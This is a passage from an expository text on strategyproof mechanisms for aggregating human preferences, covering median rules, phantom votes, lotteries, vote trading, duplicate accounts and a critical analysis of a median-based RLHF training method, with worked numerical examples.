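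With an even number of people, averaging the two middle reports can reward lying. Suppose a fourth person wants 8 metres, so the two middle reports are 2 and 6 and the robot keeps 4 metres. If the person who wants 6 reports 8 instead, the robot keeps 5, which is closer to what she wants. Always taking the lower of the two middle reports removes the problem.

### Adding fixed votes

The median is one of a larger family of strategyproof rules. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that ask each person only for her ideal value, treat everyone equally and never pick a value when everybody would prefer another. He proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind takes the median of the reports and some fixed votes, with fewer fixed votes than people. Later authors call the fixed votes *phantoms*. They give nobody a reason to lie, because they act like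 extra reports that never change.

With three people, a designer can add two fixed votes. Their positions change the rule considerably.

| Fixed votes | Distance for ideals 1, 2 and 6 | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100 | 2 | Takes the ordinary median |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | Takes the smallest report |
| 100 and 100 | 6 | Takes the largest report |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | Keeps 4 metres unless all three want less or all three want more |

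A designer who is willing to overrule a unanimous group can add two more fixed votes to set a floor and a ceiling. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) explains this in its account of Moulin's result. With fixed votes at 1.5, 1.5, 10 and 10, the robot follows the ordinary median but never keeps less than 1.5 metres or more than 10. The designer can therefore enforce a legal minimum distance without giving anyone a reason to misreport.

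Fixed votes can also protect minorities. Suppose ten residents decide what share of the day the robot spends in the northern of two districts. Three want it there all day and seven don't want it there at all. The ordinary median is 0%, so the robot would never go north. If the designer adds fixed votes at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, the median of all 21 votes is 30%, which matches the share of residents who want the robot in the north. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, show that only evenly spaced fixed votes have this proportional property.

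### Several features at once

A robot also has a speed, so people might report both an ideal distance and an ideal speed. The designer can then take the median of each separately. This coordinate-wise median is strategyproof if the robot can combine any distance with any speed and each person's ideal for one doesn't depend on the other. Nobody can then bring either median closer to their ideal by lying about that feature, and a lie about speed has no effect on distance.

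Someone who is happy with 2 metres at walking pace but wants 6 metres at cycling pace fails the second condition. She has no single honest answer about distance, because her best report depends on the speed the others choose.

The first condition fails whenever features share a limited resource. Suppose three people divide the robot's ten-hour day among three districts, and each measures her dissatisfaction by the sum of squared differences from her ideal division.

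| | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person's ideal | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Second person's ideal | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Third person's ideal | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The medians add up to only seven hours. If the designer scales them up to ten, the districts get about 4.3, 4.3 and 1.4 hours, and the first person's dissatisfaction is about 4.8. If she instead reports 8, 1 and 1, the medians become 3, 1 and 1, and scaling gives 6, 2 and 2, which lowers her dissatisfaction to 2. By understating what she wants for District 2, she moves hours to District 1, where her report couldn't raise the median directly.

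Giving the leftover hours to District 3 doesn't help. With honest reports, the split is 3, 3 and 4, and her dissatisfaction is 18. By asking for 4 hours in District 2, she takes an hour from District 3 and lowers her dissatisfaction to 14.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the average feature values a policy can achieve form a box, so any achievable value of one feature can be combined with any achievable value of another. They need this assumption for their RLHF method, which takes medians of estimated reward parameters. The assumption is demanding for a language model because longer answers tend to be both more complete and slower to read.

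### The geometric median

Another way to extend the median is to choose the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to everyone's report. On a line, this *geometric median* is the ordinary median. In several dimensions, it always lies within the region the reports span, so it never produces an impossible schedule. If three people each want the robot in a different district all day, the coordinate-wise median gives every district zero hours, while the geometric median gives each a third of the day. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) use this example in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* to argue that the coordinate-wise median is unsuitable for dividing a budget.

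Each person in effect pulls the result toward her report with the same force, however far away it is, and the result settles where the pulls cancel. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) points out that simple exaggeration is therefore useless, because moving a report directly away from the result doesn't change the direction of its pull. But a person can gain by misreporting in a way that does change the direction.

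Suppose three people choose where to put the robot's charging station. One lives at a street corner, the second lives 100 metres north of it, and the third lives many kilometres to the east. Each reported home pulls the station toward it with equal strength, and the station goes where the pulls cancel, which requires them to be 120 degrees apart. If everyone reports honestly, the station is about 58 metres from the second person's home. If she claims to live 150 metres north of the corner, it moves to about 50 metres from her real home. No other report from her would bring it closer, because the first and third pulls confine it to a fixed line.

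Here she ends up 1.15 times as far from the station by being honest as by telling her best lie. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this factor can be arbitrarily large in other cases. Large gains from lying require most people to disagree along one direction and agree along the others. The result is then much harder to move in some directions than in others, so a person may bring it closest to her ideal by pulling in a direction quite different from that of her ideal. Large gains also require her ideal to be in a very precise place.

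El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore ask what happens when many people's reports come independently from one smooth distribution with at least five dimensions. With high probability, honesty leaves a person at most about 1 + α times as far from her ideal as her best lie, where

$$1 + \alpha = \frac{1 + \Lambda}{2\sqrt{\Lambda}}$$

and Λ compares the directions in which the group resists movement most and least. (The paper proves this formula for α in two dimensions and gives it as a lower bound in more, but the Kantorovich inequality, a standard result about matrices, makes it exact in any number.) If the group resists equally in all directions, Λ is 1 and nobody gains by lying. The factor is 1.25 when Λ is 4 and about 5 when Λ is 100. So a large crowd doesn't make lying useless if it is polarized.

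Lying may also spread, because the most effective lies move reports closer to the main line of disagreement, which makes the group look more polarized and increases the next person's gain from lying. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest rescaling the features to weaken pulls along the polarized direction, but they leave open how to find the right scaling.

### Fitting a function

A single distance may not suit every street. Suppose the robot's clearance can depend on pavement width, according to f(width) = a + b × width. Each demonstrator drives on one pavement and cares only about what the robot does there. The developer knows the widths, so demonstrators can lie only about the clearance they want.

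The median is the number with the smallest total absolute difference from the reports. Regression by least absolute error extends this to functions by minimizing

$$\sum_i |y_i - f(x_i)|$$

where x_i is the width of person i's pavement and y_i is the clearance she reports. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, prove that this method is strategyproof when each person cares about one point, the set of allowed functions includes every blend of two allowed functions, and a fixed rule breaks ties. Not even a coalition can lie in a way that helps one member without hurting another.

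The proof assumes, for contradiction, that some people lie, that the fitted function changes as a result, and that no liar ends up worse off. We can assume that each liar reports exactly what the new function gives her, since this leaves the fit unchanged. Blending a little of the new function into the honest one, which was fitted to the true values, may move a liar's prediction. If it does, the prediction moves toward both her true value and her false one, since otherwise she would end up worse off. Both absolute errors therefore shrink by the same amount. The honest function has the smallest total error on the true values, so this small step can't reduce the total error on either the true or the false values. Because the total error is convex, going all the way to the new function can't reduce it either. The honest function therefore fits the false data at least as well as the new one,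 so the tie-breaking rule picks it, which contradicts the assumption that the function changed.

Under squared error, the two errors would shrink by different amounts and the argument would fail. Dekel and colleagues show that squared error, and other losses whose slope grows without limit as the error grows, can always give someone a reason to lie unless the functions are flexible enough to match every report exactly.

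The guarantee also fails when one person cares about several points. Suppose the robot must keep the same distance on every street. One demonstrator wants 1, 1 and 6 metres on her three streets, and two others each want 6 metres on one street. The median of all five values is 6, so the first demonstrator's total error is 10. If she reports 1 metre for all three streets, the median becomes 1 and her error falls to 5. For a single number, the designer could fix this by asking each person for the one distance she likes best overall and taking a median of the answers. For richer functions, Dekel and colleagues give strong evidence that no rule without payments can be both approximately strategyproof and approximately efficient.

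Chen and colleagues widen the family of safe methods by letting the developer give people different weights, as long as the weights don't depend on their reports, and add a convex penalty for complicated functions. Moulin's fixed votes are a special case of this penalty, since a fixed vote at 4 metres has the same effect as adding |y − 4|. Huang and colleagues choose the weights according to how strongly the allowed functions can change each person's prediction, which improves accuracy without giving anyone a reason to lie.

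Small changes to the method can break its guarantee, however, so each method built from medians needs its own proof. When fitting a single number, replacing the median with another percentile keeps the guarantee, but Chen and colleagues show that the corresponding method can fail when fitting a function. They also found a mistake in an earlier proof about a family of methods that combine several medians. In their counterexample, a person whose true value is 3 gets a prediction of 1 if she is honest, but a closer prediction of 1.8 if she reports 1.8.

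### Lotteries

Random dictatorship is strategyproof without any restriction on preferences. The robot draws one person at random and does what she reports wanting. Her report matters only if she is drawn, and then honesty gets her exactly what she wants. The designer must fix the odds of drawing each person before seeing the reports, but people don't need to know those odds.

A lottery can even make it safe to use the average some of the time. Huang and colleagues design a family of lotteries for regression, and the simplest one applies to the robot. The robot tosses a coin. On heads, it uses the average of the reported distances. On tails, it uses the report of one person chosen at random. Suppose each person's loss is the absolute difference between the robot's distance and her ideal. If the third person reports 15 metres instead of 6, the average rises from 3 to 6, which reduces her loss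 on heads by 3 metres. But with probability 1/6, the coin lands on tails and the robot uses her false report, which increases her loss by 9 metres. The expected reduction and the expected increase are both 1.5 metres, so she gains nothing on average by lying.

If her loss is the squared difference instead, a small lie adds little to it when the robot copies her, while even a slight shift of the average towards her ideal reduces it noticeably, because the average is far from that ideal. By reporting 8.25 metres she lowers her expected loss by about 1.1. The designer therefore has to know how people's dissatisfaction grows with distance, which the median doesn't require.

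For a function with several coefficients, Huang and colleagues' lottery picks a random group of people, matches their reports exactly, and fits the remaining reports by least squares. With absolute losses, honesty is optimal on average if the expected size of the group is at least half the number of coefficients, though a person may find after the draw that lying would have served her better.

### Menus

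Wojtowicz and colleagues adapt a classical result to show that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it works as if it offered each person a menu of outcomes that her own report cannot affect, and gave her the outcome she likes best.

Under the median rule, the third person's menu is every distance from 1 to 2 metres, because those are the other two reports. Her favorite on that menu is 2. The first person's menu runs from 2 to 6 and the second person's from 1 to 6, and both also like 2 best. A rule has to give everyone the favorite from their own menu at once, which is difficult because there is only one robot. Averaging gives each person a large menu but fails this requirement. The third person could get 6 metres by misreporting, but an honest report gets her 3.

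The result applies equally to lotteries and to many features, but it doesn't determine which menus are compatible with one another. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that nobody has a full list of the strategyproof rules for people who maximize expected reward, even for lotteries over a few alternatives, so they look for useful families within the larger class.

### A vote on each question

In one model, the deployed system answers a stream of questions, each with two possible responses. Every participant reports reward weights, which determine the response she prefers on each question, and the system chooses between the responses by vote. The voting rule can differ between questions, as long as an extra vote for a response never makes that response less likely to be chosen and a response with unanimous support is always chosen. For example, a simple majority might decide matters of style, while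 the system answers a risky request only if at least four-fifths of participants approve.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every such rule is strategyproof. A participant's total reward is the sum of her rewards on each question, and her vote on one question doesn't affect the others. Voting for the response she prefers can only help her, and her true weights produce that vote on every question, so no other weights could do better. Exaggerating doesn't help because the rule ignores how strongly she feels, though ignoring this also reduces welfare.

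This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because adding up rewards excludes many rankings, as it did when the robot had to pass two pedestrians. For example, two questions with two responses each have four combinations of answers. People could rank four arbitrary outcomes in 24 ways, but only 8 of these rankings are possible when rewards add up, because there are four ways to choose a preferred response to each question and two ways to choose which question matters more.

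Linear rewards avoid the impossibility only with the two-response format, and it returns if people can rank three responses to one prompt in any order. A language model can give a vast number of answers to a prompt, so whoever picks the two candidates has much of the power, as in a vote between two finished policies.

### Turning a lottery into one model

Random dictatorship is one of these voting rules. If the system draws a participant at random for each question and gives the response she prefers, each response wins with probability equal to its share of the votes. On average, everyone gets the same reward as if the system had drawn one participant at the start and followed her on every question.

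Running such a lottery would seem to require a separate model for each participant. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that one model can do the job. They summarize a model with parameter θ by its *impact*,

$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\alpha_z\left(\sigma(\alpha_z^\top \theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

where α_z is again the difference in features between the two responses to question z, and σ gives the probability that the model picks the first. The impact is the average amount of each feature that the model delivers beyond what coin flips would. A participant's reward relative to coin flips is her weights times the impact, so two models with the same impact are equally good for her. The theorem says that some single parameter has the same impact as the lottery, or comes as close to it as one likes.

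If there is one question and two of three participants prefer response A, the model needs to pick A two thirds of the time, which a reward difference of about 0.69 achieves. If all three prefer A, the model should always pick it. No finite reward difference can achieve this, but a large one comes very close.

The match holds only on average over all the questions. Suppose three labelers rank A, B and C in a cycle, as in the earlier election, and value their first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0. Random dictatorship picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. As before, no reward model can reproduce all three probabilities. But a model that flips a coin on every question gives each labeler an average reward of 1, the same as random dictatorship does, so she has no reason to prefer either system even though their probabilities differ on every question. As with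 pooled RLHF, the averages match only if users ask the expected mix of questions.

Wojtowicz and colleagues computed such a model from the preferences of 2,387 annotators who had compared language-model responses, each described by 15 features. The calculation is therefore feasible for a group of that size, but the researchers didn't test whether the annotators would have been honest. The guarantee covers only preferences that the features capture, and it is only approximate if training also changes how the model represents responses.

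### Coalitions

Under all these rules, no one can gain by misreporting alone. A rule is *group strategyproof* if no group can misreport together so that at least one member gains and none loses. The median meets this stricter condition. To raise it, someone at or below the median has to report a value above it, which moves the result away from her ideal. Chen and colleagues note that, for a single number and single-peaked preferences, every strategyproof rule is also group strategyproof.

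Voting on several questions fails the test because people can trade votes. Suppose three districts vote on whether the robot should make an extra stop in each. A stop benefits its own district by 3 and harms each of the others by 1. If everyone votes honestly, each stop loses two to one. If the first two districts agree to support each other's stops, both stops pass. Those two districts each gain a net 2, while the third loses 2. El-Mhamdi and colleagues report that the coordinate-wise median has the same weakness.

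The deal is hard to enforce, though. Because the voting rule is strategyproof, each partner would do better by secretly voting against the other's stop, whatever the other does. Keeping votes secret therefore helps prevent vote trading.

Coalitions don't always hurt outsiders. In the earlier example of 100 people with different favorites and a shared second choice, random dictatorship fails the group test because all 100 are better off if everyone reports the second choice as their favorite.

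Group strategyproofness doesn't rule out bribery. Suppose three people have ideals of 1, 2 and 6 metres and squared losses. The third person could pay the second to report 3 metres. This raises the median from 2 to 3, which lowers the third person's loss by 7 and raises the second person's by only 1. A payment between 1 and 7 leaves both better off.

### Duplicate accounts

A person who can open extra accounts can move the median without partners. If five people want 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 metres, the median is 3. The person who wants 9 opens two more accounts and reports 9 from each. The seven reports are now 1, 2, 3, 8, 9, 9 and 9, so the median is 8. She never lied about her ideal, and the rule is still strategyproof and group strategyproof, because both definitions assume a fixed list of participants.

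A rule is *false-name-proof*, or Sybil-proof, if it removes the incentive to create extra identities. *On the optimality of Shapley mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (2023) explains why this property needs a separate definition. Where people act under pseudonyms, as on blockchains, a rule has to specify what happens for any number of participants, and one person may pose as several of them.

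Random dictatorship isn't false-name-proof either. If the person who wants 9 metres opens two extra accounts, she holds three of the seven, and her chance of getting her way rises from 1/5 to 3/7. In a vote on each question, every extra account gives her another vote.

Some rules in Moulin's family do resist duplicate accounts. One such rule chooses 4 metres unless everyone wants less or everyone wants more, in which case it chooses the report closest to 4. With the five ideals above, it gives 4 metres, however many extra accounts report 9. The result depends only on the smallest and largest reports, and extra accounts can only widen that range, which never brings the result closer to what their owner wants. But the rule achieves this by ignoring how many people want each value, so a single participant who wants 4 metres can block 99 who want 2. A developer who wants the number of supporters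 to matter has to check identities instead.

Adding a near-copy of a response can also change which response wins. Suppose three labelers prefer response A to response B and two prefer B to A. Somebody then adds B′, a slightly worse version of B that everyone ranks just below it. If the developer pools the comparisons and counts wins, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and B′ gets 2. B now comes first, even though every labeler answered honestly and a separate vote between A and B would still favor A by three to two.

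## Approximately strategyproof reinforcement learning from human feedback

The median is strategyproof when people report exact numbers. In RLHF the learner sees only comparisons, so it must estimate each labeler's weights from a limited number of noisy answers, and errors in those estimates bring back an incentive to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues designed a training method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, to keep that incentive small. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the parameter that makes the observed data most probable.) They also claim that the learned policy approaches the one with the highest social welfare as the numbers of labelers and comparisons increase. The incentive claim holds after one repair, but the welfare claim fails for some ordinary groups of people.

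### The method step by step

Suppose k labelers each answer n comparisons between responses that have d features. The method has four steps.

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to each labeler's answers separately. This gives an estimate θ̂ᵢ of labeler i's reward parameter.
2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, large enough to contain the weights she answered with, except with some small probability δ:

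$$C_i = \left\{\theta : (\theta - \hat\theta_i)^\top \Sigma_i\, (\theta - \hat\theta_i) \le f^2\right\}, \qquad f \approx \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

3. Pick one parameter from each labeler's set and take the median of each coordinate. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set 𝒞 of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its lowest value over 𝒞, and choose the policy with the highest score:

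$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\theta \in \mathcal{C}} \theta^\top \mu(\pi)$$

The matrix Σᵢ records how the paired responses differed in labeler i's comparisons. Her confidence set is narrower in directions where the responses differed more. As before, μ(π) is the average amount of each feature that the policy π produces.

Suppose the only feature is how detailed an assistant's answers are, from −1 (very brief) through 0 (medium) to 1 (very detailed). Three labelers have estimated weights of 0.6, 0.1 and −0.4 on this feature, each accurate to within 0.2, so the median could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3. Very detailed answers could then be worth as little as −0.1, and very brief ones as little as −0.3. Medium answers are worth 0 whatever the true median is, so the method chooses them because their worst case is best. If more comparisons narrowed the uncertainty to 0.05, the median would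 certainly be positive and the assistant would give very detailed answers.

### Why the method is pessimistic

The developers collect all the comparisons before training, so the learner cannot check a policy that looks promising. If it searches through many policies for the highest estimated value, it tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. A pessimistic learner instead picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. Suppose one policy has an estimated value of 0.5 ± 0.05 and another has an estimated value of 0.6 ± 1. The second has the higher estimate, but the pessimistic learner compares the worst cases, 0.45 and −0.4, and picks the first.

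Pessimism also reduces how much the data have to cover. The chosen policy's worst-case value is at least as high as that of any other policy, including the best one. If the confidence sets contain the truth, the chosen policy's true value under the median weights is at least its worst-case value. It therefore falls short of the best policy's value by at most the amount by which the learner underestimates the best policy, so the data need to cover only the best policy well.

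But pessimism gives labelers a reason to exaggerate. The second labeler in the example has a true weight of 0.1 and gets medium answers. If she answers as if her weight were 0.5, her interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and every plausible median is positive. The assistant then gives very detailed answers, and she gains 0.1.

### How much a labeler can still gain

Theorem 4.1 says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, labeler i's expected gain from any misreport is at most

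$$c\,\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where c is a constant and κᵢ measures how well her comparisons cover the possible policies. Apart from a slowly growing logarithm, the number of other labelers has no effect on the bound, and neither does anything they report. Quadrupling the comparisons she answers halves it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the result in three cases. In the first, the learner knows everyone's reported weights exactly, and honest reporting is exactly optimal. This depends on their assumption that the feature values a policy can achieve form a box. The best policy for any set of weights then sets each feature to its maximum if its weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. Only the sign of each feature's median weight matters, and with an odd number of labelers the median is positive exactly when most of their weights are, so the method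 becomes a majority vote on each feature. A labeler who wants more detail but is in the minority can't change the result by reporting a stronger preference.

In the second case, the learner knows labeler i's weights exactly but has to estimate everyone else's. Labeler i can then gain by lying if the confidence sets tie features together. The proof that honesty is still exactly optimal fails in that situation, because it assumes she can consider each feature separately.

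Suppose the features are detail and formality, each from −1 to 1. Labeler 1 has weights (0, 1) and labeler 3 has weights (2, −1). Labeler 2 has only compared detailed casual answers with brief formal ones. Her answers show that her weight on detail is almost exactly 1 higher than her weight on formality, but give little information about either weight alone. Her weights could therefore be anywhere on the line from (0, −1) to (2, 1).

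If labeler 1 is honest, the median equals labeler 2's weights, whatever they are. The value of a detailed, casual policy is then labeler 2's detail weight minus her formality weight, which is always 1. No other policy guarantees as much, so the method chooses it, and labeler 1 gets −1. If labeler 1 instead claims a weight of 2 on detail, the median for detail is certain to be 2, while the median for formality could still be anything from −1 to 1. The method then chooses answers that are still detailed but neutral in formality. Labeler 1 gets 0 instead of −1, even though the learner knew her weights exactly.

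The problem disappears if the learner uses a separate confidence interval for each labeler's weight on each feature, because the intervals treat features independently. This discards some information, such as the difference between labeler 2's two weights, but it makes the argument for the second case work again.

In the third case, the learner estimates everybody's weights. The second case implies that no lie serves a labeler better than having the learner know her true weights. So the most she can gain by lying is what she loses when the learner estimates those weights from her honest answers instead of knowing them.

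When each weight has a separate interval, a labeler whose true weight on detail is positive gains nothing by exaggerating if her interval lies entirely above zero. If the interval includes zero, exaggerating may move the policy from neutral to detailed, as it did for the labeler with a weight of 0.1. But then her true weight can't be larger than the width of the interval, so she doesn't care much about the feature. As long as her intervals contain her true weights, her total gain is at most the sum of their widths, which shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

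### Why the data must cover every policy

The usual guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset need good data about the best policy only. The bound on lying needs good data about every policy, because the policy the method would choose if it knew labeler i's weights depends on the others' reports, and those can be anything. The coverage coefficient is therefore a maximum over all policies:

$$\kappa_i = \max_{\pi} \sqrt{\mu(\pi)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1} \mu(\pi)}$$

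Suppose 99% of a labeler's comparisons set a detailed casual answer against a brief formal one, with features that differ by (1, −1). The other 1% set a detailed formal answer against a brief casual one, with features that differ by (1, 1). The coverage value is then about 1 for a policy with features (1, −1) and 10 for a policy with features (1, 1). If the first policy is best for everyone, the data are good enough to find it. But the bound on the labeler's gain from misreporting is about seven times looser than with an even mix, where no policy has a coverage value above about 1.4. To get the same bound with the 99-to-1 mix, she would have to answer fifty times as many comparisons.

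The developer chooses which pairs to show, and a labeler can't affect her own coefficient by changing her answers. An and Du list sampling strategies, incentives, and aggregation rules among the things a platform must design when annotators may be strategic. This bound gives a specific reason to include sampling strategies, since a developer who spends the labeling budget only on the most promising responses leaves more room for manipulation.

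Under the weaker goal that honesty be nearly optimal when everyone else is honest, the data only have to cover the policy that the method produces from honest reports.

### What the welfare guarantee demands

Theorem 4.2 limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one when all labelers are honest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss in social welfare is at most

$$c\sqrt{\frac{d \log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; c\,k\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}\; \max_i \sqrt{\mu(\pi^*)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1} \mu(\pi^*)}$$

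The first part comes from using the median instead of the average. It is small only when labelers far outnumber features, and it is zero if everyone has the same weights. The second part comes from estimating the weights, and it involves only the coverage of the best policy π*.

Adding labelers reduces the first part but increases the second. If we ignore the logarithms, a developer who doubles the number of labelers has to collect four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second part constant, or eight times as many in total. Going from 100 labelers to 1,000 would take 1,000 times as many comparisons in total.

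The number of comparisons required quickly becomes impractical. Wojtowicz and colleagues worked with 2,387 annotators and 15 features. If δ = 0.05 and we set the constants and the coverage to 1 for illustration, the first part is about 0.26. Each annotator would have to answer about two billion comparisons to bring the second part down to the same size.

Most of that demand comes from the proof, which replaces the labelers' estimated weights with the true ones one labeler at a time and adds up all k errors. But if no number in a list moves by more than 0.1, the median can't move by more than 0.1 either, however long the list is. Applying this to each feature replaces the factor k with roughly the square root of d, provided the data cover all features equally well. In the same illustration, each labeler would then answer about 5,700 comparisons, and doubling the number of labelers would add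 hardly any work for each. This is still a lot of labeling per person, and some of it is unavoidable, since Kleine Buening and colleagues note that the worst-case loss of any RLHF method is at least of order √(d/n).

They extend the results to tasks with several decisions in a row, such as a delivery route. Labelers compare whole trajectories, the learner adds up the features along each one, and the box assumption now applies to the average features that a policy produces over the whole task. The bounds look the same, but their constant hides a factor of

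$$2 + e^{HLB} + e^{-HLB}$$

where H is the number of steps and LB is the largest reward possible in one step. If LB is 0.5, this factor is about 4.3 for a single step and about 150 for ten steps. To cancel that increase alone, a developer would need about 1,250 times as many comparisons. The factor reflects how little a labeler's answers reveal about the strength of a preference when she almost always chooses the same way. It probably overstates the difficulty here, since the method mainly needs the sign of each weight, and a labeler who almost always chooses the same way reveals that very quickly.

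### When the median misses the best policy

The first part of the welfare bound depends on Lemma A.2, according to which the median of the labelers' weights approaches their average as the number of labelers grows. The lemma assumes that the weights are independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails. It doesn't assume that the distribution is symmetric, and it is false without symmetry or a similar condition.

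The chatbot for college applicants that leaves out the Pell Grant shows what can go wrong. Suppose one feature measures how much the chatbot says about grants for low-income students, from −1 to 1. Of its users, 70% find this mildly annoying and have a weight of −0.1. The other 30% need the information and have a weight of 1. The average weight is

$$0.7 \times (-0.1) + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.23$$

so the best policy says as much as possible about grants, and social welfare is 0.23. The median weight is −0.1. The method therefore says as little as possible, and welfare is −0.23. If the developers draw 11 labelers at random from these users, the method picks the wrong side about 92% of the time, even with perfect estimates of their weights. With 101 labelers it does so more than 99.99% of the time. Adding labelers makes the mistake more certain.

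The lemma's proof fails because it requires fewer than half of the people to fall below the average by more than any fixed amount, however small. In this example, 70% of them are 0.33 below it. For every distribution, the median is within one standard deviation of the average, but the gap between them doesn't have to shrink as the group grows.

The lemma would still be false if it assumed a symmetric distribution. If half the population has a weight of −0.9 and half has a weight of 1.1, the distribution is symmetric around its average of 0.1. The median of an odd number of labelers is either −0.9 or 1.1, so even in a large group the method picks the wrong side about half the time. With enough data, the method finds the best policy if, for every feature, more than half of the labelers have weights on the same side of zero as the average. Many skewed distributions meet this condition, but it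 often fails when a minority cares much more than the majority.

The abstract of the final version, published at NeurIPS in 2025, still says that the method "converges to the optimal policy" under appropriate assumptions about policy coverage, and doesn't mention a symmetry condition. Coverage concerns which comparisons the labelers answer, so even complete coverage would not help the applicants who need grants.

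The same example shows that labelers who exaggerate can reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that they cannot, because a labeler's best strategy never flips the sign of a weight and at most inflates its size, which only protects the sign from estimation errors. Suppose the labelers have answered so few comparisons that the majority's weight of −0.1 is indistinguishable from zero. If they are honest, the pessimistic method leaves the feature neutral, and welfare is 0. If they exaggerate their annoyance, the method's estimate of the median becomes clearly negative, and welfare drops to −0.23.

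*Truthful Univariate Estimators* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2016) studies people who each report a number and want the estimate of the population's average to be close to their own. It shows that some strategyproof estimators beat the median when the distribution is symmetric. Such estimators are not an obvious replacement for the median in the box model, because each labeler there wants a feature pushed as far as possible in one direction. A rule that took the strength of their reports into account would encourage them to exaggerate.

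Moulin's fixed votes can only change the size of the majority the rule requires. Requiring three quarters of labelers to agree before the chatbot says less about grants would fix the example, but it would get the opposite case wrong, in which 70% strongly want less and 30% mildly want more.

### What else the guarantees assume

Besides the box, the guarantees assume that rewards are linear in known features and that labelers' answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave non-linear rewards, other models of choice and restricted classes of policies to future work. The method also requires knowing which answers came from the same person, and one person must not control several accounts. Each labeler needs at least as many comparisons as there are features before her data can determine all her weights. That is feasible with 15 features, but reward models for language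 models usually work from internal representations with thousands of dimensions, so every labeler would have to answer thousands of comparisons.

Unlike ordinary RLHF, the method has no penalty for moving the policy away from its base model. With that penalty, the size of the median matters as well as its sign, and labelers can gain by exaggerating even if the learner knows all the weights. In the earlier example, the three labelers have weights of 0.6, 0.1 and −0.4. If the base model gives very brief and very detailed answers equally often and β = 2, a median of 0.1 produces an average detail level of about 0.20. If the second labeler reports 0.6, the median rises to 0.6 and the detail level to about 0.83. Measured by her true weight of 0.1, she gains about 0.06, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't reduce this gain.

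The paper's preprint is entirely theoretical, and the abstract of the final version mentions no experiments. Nobody appears to have tested whether the method gets real or simulated labelers to report honestly, or measured how much welfare it loses on real preference data.

### Limiting what a group can get

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* sets a less demanding goal and doesn't need to know who gave which answer. It sorts people into groups by their favorite response. One of its two conditions, population-proportional alignment, requires the policy to give each group's favorite at least some fraction α of that group's share of the population. If α is 0.8, a group of 30% gets its favorite at least 24% of the time. The other condition, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group with population share w can achieve by misreporting together. The probability of its favorite response can't exceed

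$$\gamma_1 w + \gamma_2, \qquad \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = 1,\ \gamma_1 > 0$$

With γ₁ = 1, a group of 10% can never get its favorite more than 10% of the time. With γ₁ = 0.5, the limit is 55%, which leaves a small group plenty of room for manipulation. The paper points out that this condition differs from strategyproofness, since it limits how overrepresented a group can become but doesn't prevent a person from gaining by lying. A group that gets its favorite 5% of the time when honest may still have reason to lie if the limit is 55%. However, the condition covers a group acting together, while the theorem about the median covers only one labeler at a time.

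Pooled RLHF violates both conditions for every choice of α and γ₁ if it always gives the response with the highest reward. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, also violates both. With two responses and a vote of 50.1% to 49.9%, both methods give the first response every time, so a few changed votes can reverse the entire policy.

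Random dictatorship meets both conditions perfectly, but a learner that has only pooled comparisons among three or more responses can't always implement it. Suppose half the people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison is a tie. Every comparison is also a tie if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, but then B is the favorite of half the people and A of nobody. The paper's method finds which population shares are consistent with the comparisons and chooses a policy that suits them reasonably well. Its experiments cover recommendation tasks and language models.

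In the grants example, a perfectly proportional policy would provide as much information as possible about grants 30% of the time and as little as possible otherwise. Welfare would be about −0.09, which is better than the median rule's −0.23 but well below the achievable 0.23. Proportionality protects the minority according to its size but doesn't account for how much more the information matters to its members.

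### Later work

Few papers have built on the median method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* presents it as a trade-off between honest reporting and the quality of the final policy, without testing either. The closest follow-up from 2026, by Wojtowicz and colleagues, returns to pooled training. Their approach needs neither a box nor the labelers' identities, but it does need the match between training and deployment described earlier. A labeler's possible gain from misreporting shrinks as more people take part, whereas under the median method it shrinks as she answers more comparisons herself.

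They also calculate the effect of a penalty of (ρ/2)‖θ‖², which developers often add to the training loss to keep the reward weights small. The penalty shifts the average features that the system delivers by exactly −ρ times the fitted weights, so a developer can compute the shift. For example, if there is one question, the two responses differ by 1 in a single feature, and two thirds of labelers prefer the first, the system picks the first response 67% of the time without the penalty and about 62% of the time with ρ = 0.1. The penalty therefore moves pooled training away from the strategyproof rule it would otherwise approach.

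## Making a false report costly

Medians, votes and lotteries discourage lying by limiting how a report can affect the policy, but most of them don't take into account how strongly people feel. A designer can instead let reports include that information and penalize false ones. The penalty might be a worse result in the task a demonstrator is performing, a loss of money, or less influence over later training.

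### Demonstrations with real consequences

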